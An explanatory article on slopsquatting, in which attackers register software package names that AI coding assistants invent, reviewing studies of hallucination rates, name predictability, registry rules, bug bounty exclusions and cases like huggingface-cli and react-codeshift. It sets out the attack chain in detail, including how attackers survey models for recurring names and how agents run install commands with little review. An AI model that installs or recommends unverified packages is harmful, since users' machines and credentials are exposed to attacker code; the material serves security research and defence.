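# AI hallucinations that attackers can exploit, and why bug bounty programs exclude them

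## How an invented name becomes a security question

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot, sometimes hallucinate, which means they present as fact something that is false or does not exist. When a model invents a software package, code repository or web address, an outsider can often register it and decide what people will find there. Models also sometimes give wrong security advice. Most AI vendors treat all of these as quality problems and exclude them from their bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws.

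Software packages are the simplest example. Suppose a Python developer asks a chatbot for a script that turns scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. The chatbot replies with plausible code and an instruction to run `pip install invented-package` first (the name here is a placeholder). The model made that name up. A month earlier, an attacker had put a similar question to the same model, seen the same name, and uploaded a package under it. When the developer runs the command, it downloads the package and runs the attacker's code on the developer's machine, with access to whatever files and passwords the developer's account can reach. If nobody had registered the name, the command would have ended in an error message and the developer would have lost a minute.

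### Registries, package managers and agents

Programmers rarely write a whole program themselves. They build on packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published for reuse. They get these from a package registry, a public service from which anyone can install software by name. The main registry for Python is PyPI, and the main one for JavaScript is npm. Developers install packages with a package manager, a program on their own machine. Python's is pip, and JavaScript's usual one is also called npm. The package manager takes a name, then downloads and installs whatever package the registry holds under it, along with any others that package depends on. It has no way to check whether the name came from a manual, from memory or from a model's guess.

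A package hallucination is a reference in generated code or install commands to a package that is not in the public registry. It happens because a model on its own does not look names up. It produces text piece by piece based on what is likely to come next, so it can produce a plausible name that belongs to no package. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) puts such references at 3.6 to 5.0 percent of all package mentions for five recent models.

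Almost anyone can add a package to these registries. In Churilov's account, an attacker needs only an email address, since uploads are free and neither PyPI nor npm reviews a newcomer's first one. That is still broadly right, but both registries have some checks. PyPI requires new users to verify their email address and set up two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) before they can manage anything, and it now rejects addresses it identifies as disposable. According to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), npm, which GitHub owns, has begun to scan new packages automatically before anyone can install them, which typically takes about five minutes. Depending on the result, npm publishes the package, holds it for human review, or blocks it. Crude malware may therefore no longer get through on npm, but a person still does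 not examine each new package, and newcomers to either registry don't have to justify claiming an unused name.

The developer in the example read the command and typed it in. An agent, which is an AI application that can use tools to do things like run commands or download files, can do both steps itself. Many coding assistants now work this way. The Hacker News' *New HalluSquatting Attack Could Trick AI Coding Assistants Into Installing Botnet Malware* (2026) explains that they have a built-in terminal (a window for typing commands to the computer). Some run commands with little human review, so the developer may never see the invented name.

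### The links of the chain

The attack needs five things to happen, and it fails if any one of them does not.

1. Invention: a model answers a request with the name of a package that does not exist.
2. Prediction: the attacker works out in advance which names a model will invent, usually by asking it the kind of question developers ask and checking its answers against the registry.
3. Registration: the attacker uploads a package under one of those names. The name has to be registrable, that is, one the registry would let an outsider claim. PyPI, for instance, keeps a list of names that nobody may use.
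4. Retrieval: a developer or an agent later gets the same name from a model, and the package manager downloads the attacker's package.
5. Execution: the attacker's code runs on the victim's machine.

*Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) and Churilov both divide the attack into six steps, starting with the attacker questioning a model and finding a name that it invents. The name is useful to the attacker only if it comes up again for somebody else. The more often it does, the more likely the attacker is to benefit from registering it.

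In Churilov's model of the attack, the attacker pays only to query the AI systems. He estimates that this would cost about $1,160 for a survey as large as his own, which covered roughly 200,000 responses.

For years, JavaScript's `npm install` command let every package run its own scripts during installation, including packages the developer had never heard of that were installed only because another package depended on them. Andrew Nesbitt (2026), in *npms defaults are bad*, complained that npm granted this privilege to every package when very few need it. Version 12 of npm, released in July 2026, no longer runs these scripts unless the developer explicitly allows them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). This closes the attacker's quickest route, but developers generally install packages to use them, and malicious code in a package can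 still run as soon as the developer's program loads it. In Python, pip may run a package's code during installation if the attacker supplies the package as source code that pip has to build first.

### The 2023 demonstration and the word "slopsquatting"

In June 2023, Bar Lanyado, then a researcher at the security company Vulcan Cyber, showed that every step in the chain could work. For *Can you trust ChatGPT's package recommendations?* (Lanyado, 2023), he collected popular how-to questions on more than 40 subjects from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. He put them to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, and after each answer asked for more packages that would do the job. He then looked up the package names that appeared in the answers' install commands. Of 201 questions about Node.js, a system for running JavaScript outside the browser, more than 40 led ChatGPT to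 recommend at least one package that nobody had published on npm. More than 80 of the 227 Python questions also led it to recommend at least one unpublished package. Altogether he collected over 150 unpublished names.

For the demonstration, Lanyado played both attacker and victim. As the attacker, he asked ChatGPT how to connect a Node.js program to ArangoDB, a database. ChatGPT recommended a package with the same name as the database, but no such package existed on npm. Lanyado published one containing a script that only sent him the computer's name, the package's name and the folder it was in. As the victim, he then asked ChatGPT a similar question, received the same recommendation, installed the package and saw the data arrive on his server. The script ran during installation, which npm allowed then. Under npm's 2026 defaults, it would have needed the victim's permission.

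This demonstration used one invented name from one model, and the victim knew about it. It showed that nothing in the system stops the attack, but not whether strangers would install the package. To find out, Lanyado uploaded an empty package under another invented name and counted its downloads over three months. He published the result in March 2024 in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*.

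Lanyado's term was "AI package hallucination", which describes the model's error better than it describes the attack. The word "slopsquatting" dates from April 2025. By Nesbitt's account, he was talking with Seth Larson, a developer-in-residence at the Python Software Foundation, the organisation behind PyPI, about the records that registries keep of failed requests. These records contain the names of packages that people tried and failed to install, so they would show both defenders and attackers which invented names are worth registering. Nesbitt has since heard the records described as "toxic waste" for this reason. He remarked that the attack needed a good name, Larson suggested "slopsquatting", and Nesbitt posted it on the social network Mastodon. Gooding (2025), writing for the security company Socket, was already explaining the word to readers on 8 April, and Willison (2025) reproduced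 Nesbitt's definition on his blog four days later. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Informal discussion on 'slopsquatting' and package hallucination attacks* (2025) notes that the word combines "AI slop", a dismissive term for low-grade machine-made content, with "typosquatting".

Slopsquatting means registering a package under a name that AI models invent, so that people who follow the model's suggestion install it. It resembles two older attacks. Typosquatting means registering a name close to a well-known one to catch typing errors. Dependency confusion means registering a company's internal package name on a public registry so that the company's tools fetch the public copy. The researcher Alex Birsan made dependency confusion famous in 2021 and collected bug bounties for it. A slopsquatter doesn't need to wait for a typing error or learn a company's internal package names, because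 the model gives the victim the wrong name. Slopsquatting overlaps slightly with typosquatting in practice, since Churilov found that some invented names differ from a real package's name by a single character.

### Bounties, disclosure policies and vulnerabilities

A bug bounty program is a company's standing offer to pay outside researchers for finding security flaws in its products. A vulnerability disclosure policy tells outsiders where to send a report and what kind of testing the company permits, but offers no reward. It usually also promises not to take legal action against people who keep to those limits. A company can have both, and a report that earns nothing under the bounty program may still be welcome under the policy. If a company has only a bounty program, researchers with something else to report may have nowhere to send it. When Churilov wanted to warn the registries about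 invented names in April 2026, npm's security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports. Its support portal sent people with reports about the registry to a bounty program that he considered unsuited to academic disclosure.

Each bounty program has a scope, a set of written rules defining which products researchers may test and which kinds of finding the company will accept. A report outside the scope normally earns no reward. Companies set these limits because someone has to read and reproduce every report, and because paying for a type of finding that anyone can generate by the hundred would be expensive. An excluded finding may therefore still be harmful.

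Security teams usually reserve the word "vulnerability" for a flaw that lets an attacker cross a boundary the system should enforce. Examples include a bug in an online service that shows one customer another customer's files, or one that lets a stranger run commands on the company's servers. A tax program that adds up a column wrongly has a defect, perhaps a costly one, but not a vulnerability, because the error doesn't let an attacker cross such a boundary. Teams then consider exploitability, which is how practical it would be for an attacker to use the flaw to cause harm, given the access, cost and luck required.

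Slopsquatting fits this scheme awkwardly. Churilov's attacker uses the registries only through their public pages and tools, and does not break into the AI vendor's systems, tamper with the model's training or have special access to the victim's computer. To the model vendor, the event looks like a wrong answer, similar to a wrong date or a misquoted statute. To the registry, it looks like normal use, because one user published a package and another downloaded it, and npm's terms permit both. The victim would call it a compromise, because a stranger's code is running on their machine.

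People in the field disagree about who should act. In *Slopsquatting for the common good*, a discussion on the Python community's forum, a participant explained that he and a friend had registered a batch of likely names on PyPI to keep attackers from getting them. One person replied that "LLMs hallucinating package names is not PyPi’s responsibility, it’s vibe coders’ responsibility" (vibe coders are people who accept a model's code without really reading it). Another told him that mass registration broke PyPI's rules and that he should ask its administrators to prohibit the names instead. Neither commenter spoke for PyPI.

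The vendors' position has some merit, because the attacker changes nothing in the vendor's own systems. `pip install invented-package` produces an error until the attacker registers the name, and then it installs malware, even though the model's answer stays the same. But the victim had no reason to install that package except that the model recommended it.

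## How often models invent package names, and how predictable the names are

Researchers have repeatedly measured how often models invent package names, and their results range from under 1 percent to nearly half. Much of that variation comes from differences in what they counted and how. They have paid less attention to whether models invent the same names repeatedly, which matters more to an attacker.

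### The 2024 baseline

Later researchers usually compare their work with *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), which tested three commercial models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo) and 13 open models that anyone can download. All 16 wrote Python and 14 also wrote JavaScript. Half of the prompts were popular Stack Overflow questions. The other half were coding requests, each written by a language model from the description of a heavily downloaded package. Each model answered about 19,200 prompts per language, which produced 576,000 code samples.

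It is hard to tell which packages a piece of code needs. Python programs import modules, the units of code inside a package, and a module's name can differ from its package's name. For example, code containing `import cv2` needs the package `opencv-python`. The researchers therefore avoided import lines and collected package names in three other ways. They searched the answers for `pip install` and `npm install` commands, gave each code sample back to the model and asked which packages the code required, and asked the model which packages would help with the original question. They checked every name against lists of all packages on PyPI and npm on 10 January 2024 and counted a missing name as a hallucination.

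The models produced 2.23 million package references, of which 440,445 (19.7 percent) were to packages that did not exist. The average rate was 5.2 percent for the commercial models and 21.7 percent for the open ones. These are mention-level rates, meaning the share of a model's package references that are hallucinated. The invented references contained 205,474 different names, so an attacker has many to choose from, but it is difficult to find one that other people will also receive.

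Few of these references came from install commands that a user could paste into a terminal. In GPT-4 Turbo's Python test, such commands supplied 1,381 of the 76,313 references, and 52 of the 1,381 named a package that did not exist, or about one bad command for every 370 answers. The researchers had asked for code with as little explanation as possible, which left little room for install commands, so an ordinary chat might contain more. The other references came from the two follow-up questions, whose instructions generally required the reply to begin with a package name. The 5.2 percent therefore mostly describes what happens when a developer asks a commercial model which packages to install, and is a poor guide to how often a model gives a harmful command without being asked for one.

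### Asking the same question ten times

Spracklen and colleagues also tested whether models repeat the names they invent. They took 500 Python prompts that had already produced an invented name, ran each one ten more times, and counted how often the original name appeared again. They ran the test on GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5, CodeLlama 7B and DeepSeek 6.7B.

Of the invented names, 43 percent came back all ten times and 39 percent never came back. The study also found that 58 percent came back more than once, a figure that includes the 43 percent. By subtraction, about 15 percent came back between two and nine times and about 3 percent exactly once. Most names therefore came back either every time or never, and an attacker can easily tell which by asking the same question again.

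The 43 percent figure applies only to names that a model had already invented once, and to prompts repeated word for word. It is not the chance that a developer will be given an invented package name. Developers phrase the same need in many ways, and the test did not measure how many of the names recur when the prompt is reworded.

The temperature setting may also have contributed to the repetition. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words, and most models run at 0.7 to 1 by default. In the main experiment, the researchers used 0.7 for writing code but 0.01 for the questions about packages. At 0.01, a model gives nearly the same reply every time. If they kept that setting for the repetition test, it caused some of the 43 percent, and users of ordinary chat products would see less repetition.

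Most invented names do not come from random sampling. The OpenAI models invented only slightly fewer names at temperature 0 than at temperature 1. When the researchers restricted the four models to their most likely next words, the rate rose slightly. An invented name is often the model's most likely output, so it can recur.

An attacker generally has to query a model to find these names, because a list of real packages gives little help. Only 13.4 percent of the invented Python names were within two single-character changes of a real package's name, and nearly half were at least six changes away. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) describes *HFuzzer*, a tool that generates varied coding tasks and gets a larger number of different invented Python names from models than an earlier tool did. It is meant for testing models, but an attacker could use the same technique to automate the querying.

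### Other languages and model sizes

Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *Importing Phantoms*, tested 11 models on JavaScript, Python and Rust. The share of responses containing at least one invented package ranged from 0.22 to 46.15 percent. These generation-level rates are not comparable with the mention-level rates above. The researchers also took names from import lines, which Spracklen and colleagues had rejected as an unreliable source.

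Each model answered only 91 prompts, five times per language, so the lowest score, 0.22 percent, represents one bad answer in 455. Some prompts were written to ask for packages that do not exist, and models invented packages nearly twice as often on these as on ordinary requests.

On average, the models invented package names least often in JavaScript (14.7 percent) and more often in Python (23.1 percent) and Rust (24.7 percent). Krishna and colleagues suggest that registry size contributes to the difference. JavaScript's registry, npm, held almost 3.4 million packages at the time, while Rust's, crates.io, held about 170,000, so a guessed name was more likely to match a real package on npm. This would lower the measured rate for JavaScript even if the models were no better at naming its packages.

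Larger models generally invented fewer packages, with some exceptions. Meta's Llama 3.1 averaged 15.2 percent with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and 22.8 percent with 70 billion. Nemotron, which NVIDIA made by further training the 70-billion version, averaged 1.8 percent. Three of the study's four authors work for NVIDIA, and the sample is small, but such a wide gap between models of equal size suggests that later training can matter more than size.

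Small models still invent many package names. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, including some very small ones, and found that 24.7 percent of Python package references were hallucinated. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters produced 100,896 references, 48,330 of them to packages that do not exist. Developers who run a small model on their own machine to keep their code private may therefore see more invented names than users of the large commercial services.

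### Five models in 2026

In April 2026, Churilov tested five newer models on the prompts that Spracklen and colleagues had released. He collected one answer per prompt from each model, for a total of 199,840. The percentages below come from the fourth version of his paper, published in November 2026, which replaces the numbers in all earlier versions.

| Model | Package mentions that are hallucinated | Python only | JavaScript only | Answers with at least one invented name | Answers without usable code |
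|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 4.38 | 2.04 | 2.34 | 1.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 | 5.13 | 1.67 | 2.75 | 18.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 | 5.64 | 2.74 | 3.39 | 8.11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80 | 5.51 | 2.93 | 2.66 | 1.97 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 | 5.95 | 2.67 | 2.15 | 31.51 |

The share of answers that contain an invented name is more useful to a user than the rate per mention. It ranges from about one answer in 47 to one in 29. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention but the lowest per answer, largely because nearly a third of its replies contained no usable code and therefore no package names. Without those replies, about 3.1 percent of its answers contain an invented name, more than for Haiku or DeepSeek.

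Churilov concludes that the newer models invent package names about as often as the best commercial models of 2024, and that leading open models have caught up with closed ones. DeepSeek V3.2, the only one of the five models that anyone can download, has a rate similar to the others. He compares Haiku's 3.63 percent with GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59 percent, the lowest figure in the 2024 study, but the 3.59 percent covers only Python. GPT-4 Turbo's rate for both languages is about 3.8 percent.

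The three commercial models of 2024 invented package names at average rates of about 4.5 percent in Python and 6.0 percent in JavaScript. The five models of 2026 average 5.3 and 2.4 percent, so on these figures only JavaScript has improved. All five do worse in Python, whereas the 2024 models generally did worse in JavaScript.

Comparisons between the 2024 and 2026 results are less reliable than they look, because the researchers collected package names differently. In 2026, Churilov took names from install commands and import lines, without the follow-up questions used in 2024, and this probably affected the results. In 2024, almost every test found more hallucinations in response to Stack Overflow questions than to machine-written requests. In 2026, the same prompts produced the opposite result in all five models. Many Stack Overflow questions need no extra package, so the 2024 follow-up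 questions may have led models to name one anyway. This difference in method doesn't affect comparisons among the five 2026 models.

Churilov's prompts had been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would make the measured rates too low. He collected only one answer per prompt, so his results can't show whether names repeat or whether the 43 percent figure from 2024 still holds. He didn't test the small models people run at home, or agents that can look names up. DeepSeek's service also returned the identifier of a different model during the run, so it is uncertain which version produced the DeepSeek results.

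### How counting mistakes inflate the rates

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave rates of 4.62 to 6.10 percent and listed 127 names that all five models invented. He has withdrawn those figures, but many web pages still repeat them. When he rechecked the names, the number of hallucinated mentions across the five models fell by a fifth, from 7,955 to 6,363.

More than half of the drop, 906 mentions, came from correct import lines in which the module name differs from the package name. For example, `import cv2` works if `opencv-python` is installed, but a program that looks for a package called `cv2` will wrongly report a hallucination if it finds none. Churilov removed these cases with a published table that matches module names to package names. The table covers about 1,157 common modules, so his count probably still includes some rarer mismatches.

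Another 299 mentions were of packages that already existed when the model named them. The earlier versions had checked names against package lists saved in 2025, so real packages published later could be wrongly counted as invented. For the fourth version, Churilov queried the live registries in November 2026, using two methods for each registry in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. Where a package existed, he compared its creation date with the date of the model's answer, and he still counted the name as a hallucination if the package was created later. A further 305 mentions were of names that neither registry would accept, such as names containing spaces. He dropped most of the rest because their status was unclear.

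Python's standard library modules cause a similar error because they come with the language and mostly have no entry on PyPI. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* would have reported a Python rate of 32.3 percent instead of 24.7 percent if it had not excluded them. Churilov found no such names among his earlier candidates, so the error did not distort his figures.

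Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, ran into these problems while building a detector for small models. Their first version extracted ordinary English words as package names, and it gave up on 79 percent of prompts because it still flagged an invented package after a retry. After they corrected the extraction and matched common module names to packages, it gave up on 30 percent of an overlapping set of prompts.

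They also report that half of the 179 names their final detector flagged were already on PyPI, and describe these as squats or poor imitations of real projects. But 54 of those 90 flags were for six names, including `pil` and `skimage`, which programmers correctly use to import well-known packages, so many of the supposed imitations may be correct code. The result is therefore weak evidence that attackers have already registered half of the names small models recommend.

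Import names can still be dangerous because a developer who sees a missing-module error may type the module's name after `pip install`, and pip will fetch whatever package has that exact name. Churilov therefore kept an import name in his count if any model had also used it in an install command.

### Names that every model invents

After the corrections, Churilov counted 2,282 different invented names. All five models produced 104 of them, called universal hallucinations, which comprise 88 Python names and 16 JavaScript names. An attacker who registers one can reach users of all five models without knowing which model a victim uses. However, outsiders cannot register four of the JavaScript names, because their prefix belongs to an existing organisation.

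The 104 names make up less than 5 percent of all the invented names but account for 2,699 of the 6,363 hallucinated mentions, or about 42 percent. The other 2,178 names average fewer than two mentions each. Part of this concentration follows from the definition, since a name needs at least five mentions to come from five models. The concentration still helps an attacker, who can ignore most of the list.

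Any single universal name is still rare. The 104 universal names appeared 2,699 times in 199,840 answers, an average of about 26 times each, or roughly once in every 7,700 answers. If developers sent these models a million requests with the same mix of subjects, an average universal name would appear about 130 times. The number of victims would be lower, because some developers would never run the install command.

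These averages hide a lot of variation. The prompts cover many programming subjects, and a name connected with one database will presumably appear mostly when people ask about that database. An attacker would therefore look for a stable name tied to a common question. Churilov's data cannot show how often people actually ask such questions, and the AI vendors, who could count them, have not contributed those figures to any of these studies.

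Spracklen and colleagues argue that, given tens of millions of code completions, even a rate of a fraction of a percent would mean tens of thousands of invented packages a day. That is a fair point about total errors, but attackers gain only from the names they have registered, and most invented names appear too rarely to be worth registering.

Apart from the names that every model invented, the models overlap only partly. For each pair of models, Churilov divided the number of invented names that both produced by the number that either produced. The average was 22 percent. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini overlapped most, sharing 344 of 1,005 names, or 34 percent. Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet come from the same company but shared only 18 percent. In the 2024 study, 81 percent of invented names were each produced by only one model, even though several models belonged to the same families.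 An attacker who surveys one model can therefore predict the names its users might see much better than the names other models' users might see.

### Why models arrive at the same wrong names

Churilov suggests two causes for the universal names. One is that the models share training text. AI companies collect much of the same public material, including tutorials and forum posts that often refer to a package by its module name or a nickname. Models that learn from this loose usage can all produce the same wrong install command.

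Models also invent package names by extending a naming convention too far. On npm, an organisation can publish packages under its own prefix, such as `@ember/`. The JavaScript framework Ember uses the same form for modules inside its main package, such as `@ember/service`, which does not exist as a separate package. A model that has seen many real packages named this way treats the module as a package to install.

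Both explanations fit the data, but neither has been tested directly. If they are right, a company that improves its own model will not fix the problem in other companies' models. Churilov also suggests that Python rates are higher because Python package names follow several styles, with hyphens, underscores or a single word, and often differ from module names, which gives a model more ways to produce a plausible but wrong name.

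In the 2024 study by Spracklen and colleagues, only 133 of 76,489 invented Python names belonged to packages that had once existed and later disappeared from PyPI, fewer than the researchers had expected. Confusion between languages explains more, since 8.7 percent of the invented Python names belonged to real JavaScript packages. Models also invented more names when asked about recent topics, which their training data would have covered thinly or not at all.

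A lack of knowledge only partly explains why models invent package names. When the researchers asked models whether particular packages were valid, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek were right more than 75 percent of the time, including about names they had invented themselves while writing code.

### What changes when the tool can look names up

All of these rates are for models that answered without looking anything up. Many coding assistants can now search the web or read documentation, which should catch names that do not exist. In *Slopsquatting*, a report for the security company Trend Micro, Park tested how much this helps. He gave 100 deliberately difficult web-development tasks to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, mostly from the first half of 2025. Each task combined at least four specialised areas and called for the latest Python libraries. Most answers contained no invented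 names, but on some tasks a model invented two to four.

Park then took the ten tasks that had produced the most invented names and ran them by hand in three coding tools. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI invented roughly half as many names as the plain models. Cursor, which he had connected to current documentation and live web search, did best but still invented some. One cause was that the search returned terms from JavaScript projects, which Cursor reused as Python package names without checking PyPI.

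Ten tasks are too few to measure the improvement precisely, and Park probably exaggerated it by choosing the tasks on which models had done worst. Some of those results will have been bad luck, so a second run would probably have looked better even without new tools. His count also seems to include the import-name mistake. The supposedly invented name in his printed example, `opentelemetry`, is the correct module name for a real package called `opentelemetry-api`. The ordering of the tools is plausible, but "roughly half" is a loose estimate.

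AI tools do not always search the web when they can, so two people using the same tool for the same job can face very different risks. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) tested this with code repositories instead of packages, using Cursor's command-line version with six models. For four of them, web search cut the rate of invented repositories to between 1.5 and 8 percent. Of the two Claude models, Opus searched readily and invented nothing, while Sonnet did not search and invented repositories 71.5 percent of the time. The wording of the request also affected whether models searched. In one comparison, Gemini and GPT models nearly always searched when told to clone a repository (download a copy of it), but rarely or never when asked to print the command for doing so. Sonnet tended to do the reverse.

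These tests measured what happens when nobody has registered the invented name. A lookup then finds nothing and the tool can correct itself, but without the lookup the user would only have seen an error message. Spracklen and colleagues point out that once an attacker registers the name, the same lookup finds a package and appears to confirm that the model was right.

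## From an invented name to an installed package

An attacker who has found a package name that models keep inventing still has to register it. PyPI and npm both have rules that block a good part of the names attackers find this way.

### Which names an outsider can register

Besides keeping its list of prohibited names, PyPI normalises names by ignoring capitalisation and treating hyphens, underscores and dots as the same character. Whoever owns `opencv-python` therefore also owns `OpenCV_Python`. PyPI also refuses a new name that is too similar to an existing one, such as one that differs only by a missing hyphen.

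On npm, the strongest barrier is the scope, a prefix such as `@ember/` under which only its owner can publish. In one of Churilov's examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 made up a package under `@opentelemetry`, a scope that already holds 170 real packages, so no outsider could have claimed the name. If the model makes up the scope too, anyone can claim it by creating an organisation with that name, provided the name is free. When npm removes malware, it often leaves a security placeholder, an empty package that keeps the name occupied.

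In April 2026, Churilov sent his list of universal names, which all five of his models had invented, to PyPI's security team and to the security company Socket. He asked which names an outsider could register. PyPI's team replied that its prohibited list and normalisation rules left 41 of the Python names open. Socket reviewed the 18 JavaScript names and found 12 open. Of the other six, four were in Ember's scope, one was already a published package, and one was a security placeholder.

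Those answers concern the old list, which included names he has since removed. According to his stored data, the list had 121 Python names (he had originally reported 109), and only 88 remained after his corrections. PyPI's team did not say which 41 names it meant, so he can't tell how many of them are among the 88, and he gives no new estimate in the fourth version of his paper. He has asked PyPI for the names. Since 33 names were removed, between 8 and 41 of the remaining 88 were open to outsiders that spring.

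The JavaScript count is more reliable. The two names that dropped off the list were the published package and the placeholder, which were already unavailable to register, so all 12 of Socket's candidates remain. But Socket does not run npm, and Churilov did not register any names to test Socket's judgement.

Like PyPI, npm refuses names that are too close to existing ones, as a defence against typosquatting. Durnas argues in *What is Slopsquatting?* that this does not stop slopsquatters because invented names do not resemble registered ones. That is true of most invented names, but less so of the universal ones. Of the 88 Python names, 49 are one character away from a real package name, as are 5 of the 16 JavaScript names. PyPI's rule on similar names may explain why outsiders could not register so many of the Python names, although its security team gave no breakdown. On npm, Socket considered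 all five near-matches registrable.

Python and JavaScript are easier targets than some other languages. In Lanyado's 2024 survey, the models also invented many packages for Go and .NET, but an attacker could not have used many of the names in either case. Go has no central registry, and a package's name is the web address of its code. Many of the invented names pointed to a GitHub account or a domain that already belonged to somebody else. Microsoft's .NET platform has a registry, but it reserves prefixes such as Microsoft, AWSSDK and Google for their owners.

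Churilov's full survey cost about $1,160, of which $629 went to the two Anthropic models. An attacker can find candidate names for much less, since DeepSeek's 39,969 answers cost $11.

### Whether anyone registers them

Churilov was able to measure this because outsiders could have read some of the invented names but not others. He disclosed his list privately on 29 April 2026, but the next day he accidentally uploaded it to his public code repository, where it stayed until 7 November. An open research archive also held a copy, which people downloaded 20 times, and another user's public copy of the repository still contains the list. He had also printed some of the names in early versions of his paper. He could therefore check whether outsiders registered the published names more often than the unpublished ones.

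He fixed his plan before he queried the registries in November. The published group was the 104 universal names, of which 13 were printed in his paper and 91 appeared only in the leaked list. The unpublished group was the other 2,178 invented names. A name that all five models invent may attract registrations for other reasons, such as being an obvious choice. For his main test he therefore compared the published names with 128 unpublished ones that exactly four models had invented, matching them by length and by how often they came up. He counted the names registered between the start of exposure and 7 November, which was about six months for most names.

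In the main test, outsiders had registered none of 87 published names and 2 of 101 unpublished ones. The rate for published names was 2.0 percentage points lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true differences that fit the data) from 6.9 points lower to 2.5 points higher. Across all the names, outsiders had registered 1 of the 104 published names (1.0 percent) and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones (1.1 percent). The interval for that difference runs from 1.1 points lower to 4.2 points higher for published names.

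So there was no rush on the published names, but a smaller effect is still possible. Churilov calculates that the main test could reliably detect only a large rise, from 1 percent to about 10.5 percent. At the upper end of the interval for all names, publication would have raised the share from about 1 percent to about 5 percent. The leak also had a small known audience, so it doesn't show that a widely read website could safely print such a list.

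Outsiders registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names in about six months. For the unpublished names among them, the median wait before registration was 89 days. Churilov did not inspect the files in 22 of the 25 packages. Of the other three, one is an empty reservation, one contains only a description file and was registered under a name he had printed in his paper, and one carried malware and has since been replaced by npm with a placeholder. The confirmed rate of malicious registration is therefore 1 in 2,282. If all 22 uninspected packages were also malicious, the rate would be about 1 percent.

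There was also no comparison with equally plausible names that no model invents. PyPI and npm together hold about five million packages, and people add new ones all the time, so some of the 25 publishers may have thought of the same name for an honest project.

### Names that had already carried malware

Some of the names that the models suggested had belonged to malicious packages before the survey began. Thirteen were names of JavaScript packages that npm had already replaced with security placeholders, and ten were names of Python packages that had disappeared from PyPI. All 23 have malware records in OSV, a public database of security problems in open-source software. Churilov considers such names natural targets because the models still suggest them after the registries have removed the malware.

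Attackers cannot register the 13 npm names as long as the placeholders remain. The ten Python names are safe only if PyPI's administrators have prohibited them.

A malware record does not prove that a criminal uploaded the package. Bug bounty researchers also publish packages to show that a company's tools would fetch them, and the databases list many of these as malicious. Paul McCarty said on a June 2026 podcast from OpenSourceMalware, which catalogues malicious packages, that he could trace between 25 and 41 percent of the malicious packages added to OSV in late 2024 to bounty researchers. Some of the 23 may also have come from researchers. The records also don't show whether the uploader got the name from a model, a typing error or a company's internal code.

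### Whether anyone installs them

The best-known evidence is the empty package that Lanyado uploaded to PyPI in December 2023. He had noticed models recommending the command `pip install huggingface-cli`, which uses the name of a real command-line tool as a package name. The tool came from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and was part of a package called `huggingface_hub`.

Lanyado counted more than 30,000 "authentic" downloads of the package in three months. He also found that several large companies used or recommended it in their public repositories. One was Alibaba. The installation instructions for its research project GraphTranslator included the command by February 2024, according to The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024).

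A download count is the number of times a registry's servers sent out a package's files. It includes requests from mirrors (servers that keep a copy of the registry), security scanners that fetch every new upload, and automated build systems, which may download the same package many times a day for a single project. It leaves out installations from a copy already saved on the user's machine or a company server. One developer can therefore account for hundreds of downloads or none.

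Lanyado uploaded a second dummy package under a nonsense name that nobody would look for, and used its downloads to estimate how many of the first package's downloads came from scanners that download everything. This is a sensible control for scanners, but it doesn't remove repeated downloads by build systems. It also can't separate people who followed a model's suggestion from people who copied the command from Alibaba's page, or who knew the tool and guessed that the package had the same name.

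*Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, a news item from the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, also says it is unclear whether the downloads came from generated code, bad advice on bulletin boards or user error. It and The Register both put the total at more than 15,000, half the figure in Lanyado's own post for the same three months. The post says the count was still rising, so the higher figure may have been taken later.

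Even 15,000 downloads is a lot for an empty package that nobody had advertised. An attacker in Lanyado's place would almost certainly have got code onto other people's machines. The download count doesn't show how many machines that would have been, or how many of their owners got the package's name from a model.

### A wrong name that people copied

A case from January 2026 involved far fewer downloads but can be traced more clearly to a model. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen describes searching GitHub for `npx` commands that named packages nobody had published. `npx` comes with npm and downloads and runs a package in one step. More than 200 repositories contained `npx react-codeshift`, but no such package existed. A model had apparently blended the names of `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`, two real packages that help programmers update old code.

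Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, traced the name to a batch of changes made to a public repository on 17 October 2025. The changes added 47 "skills" written by a language model, apparently without human review. A skill is a text file of instructions for an AI agent on how to do a particular job, often including the commands to run. Other people then copied the repository. About 100 copies kept the file in its original place, one user put it into more than 30 of their own repositories, and somebody translated it into Japanese. By the time Eriksen claimed the name, it was in 237 repositories.

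This route makes the attacker's work easier. A model needed to invent the name only once, because every agent that loaded the skill then got it from the file. The attacker could have found the name by searching GitHub, without querying a model.

Eriksen registered the name on 14 January with an empty package. It had about 74 downloads on the first day, which he attributes to mirrors and scanners. In his experience, a newly claimed name that nobody uses gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day and none after that. This one had 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the next five days. He attributes those 12 downloads to agents following the skill files. He may be right, but curious people trying the command, or one agent running it several times, could produce the same count.

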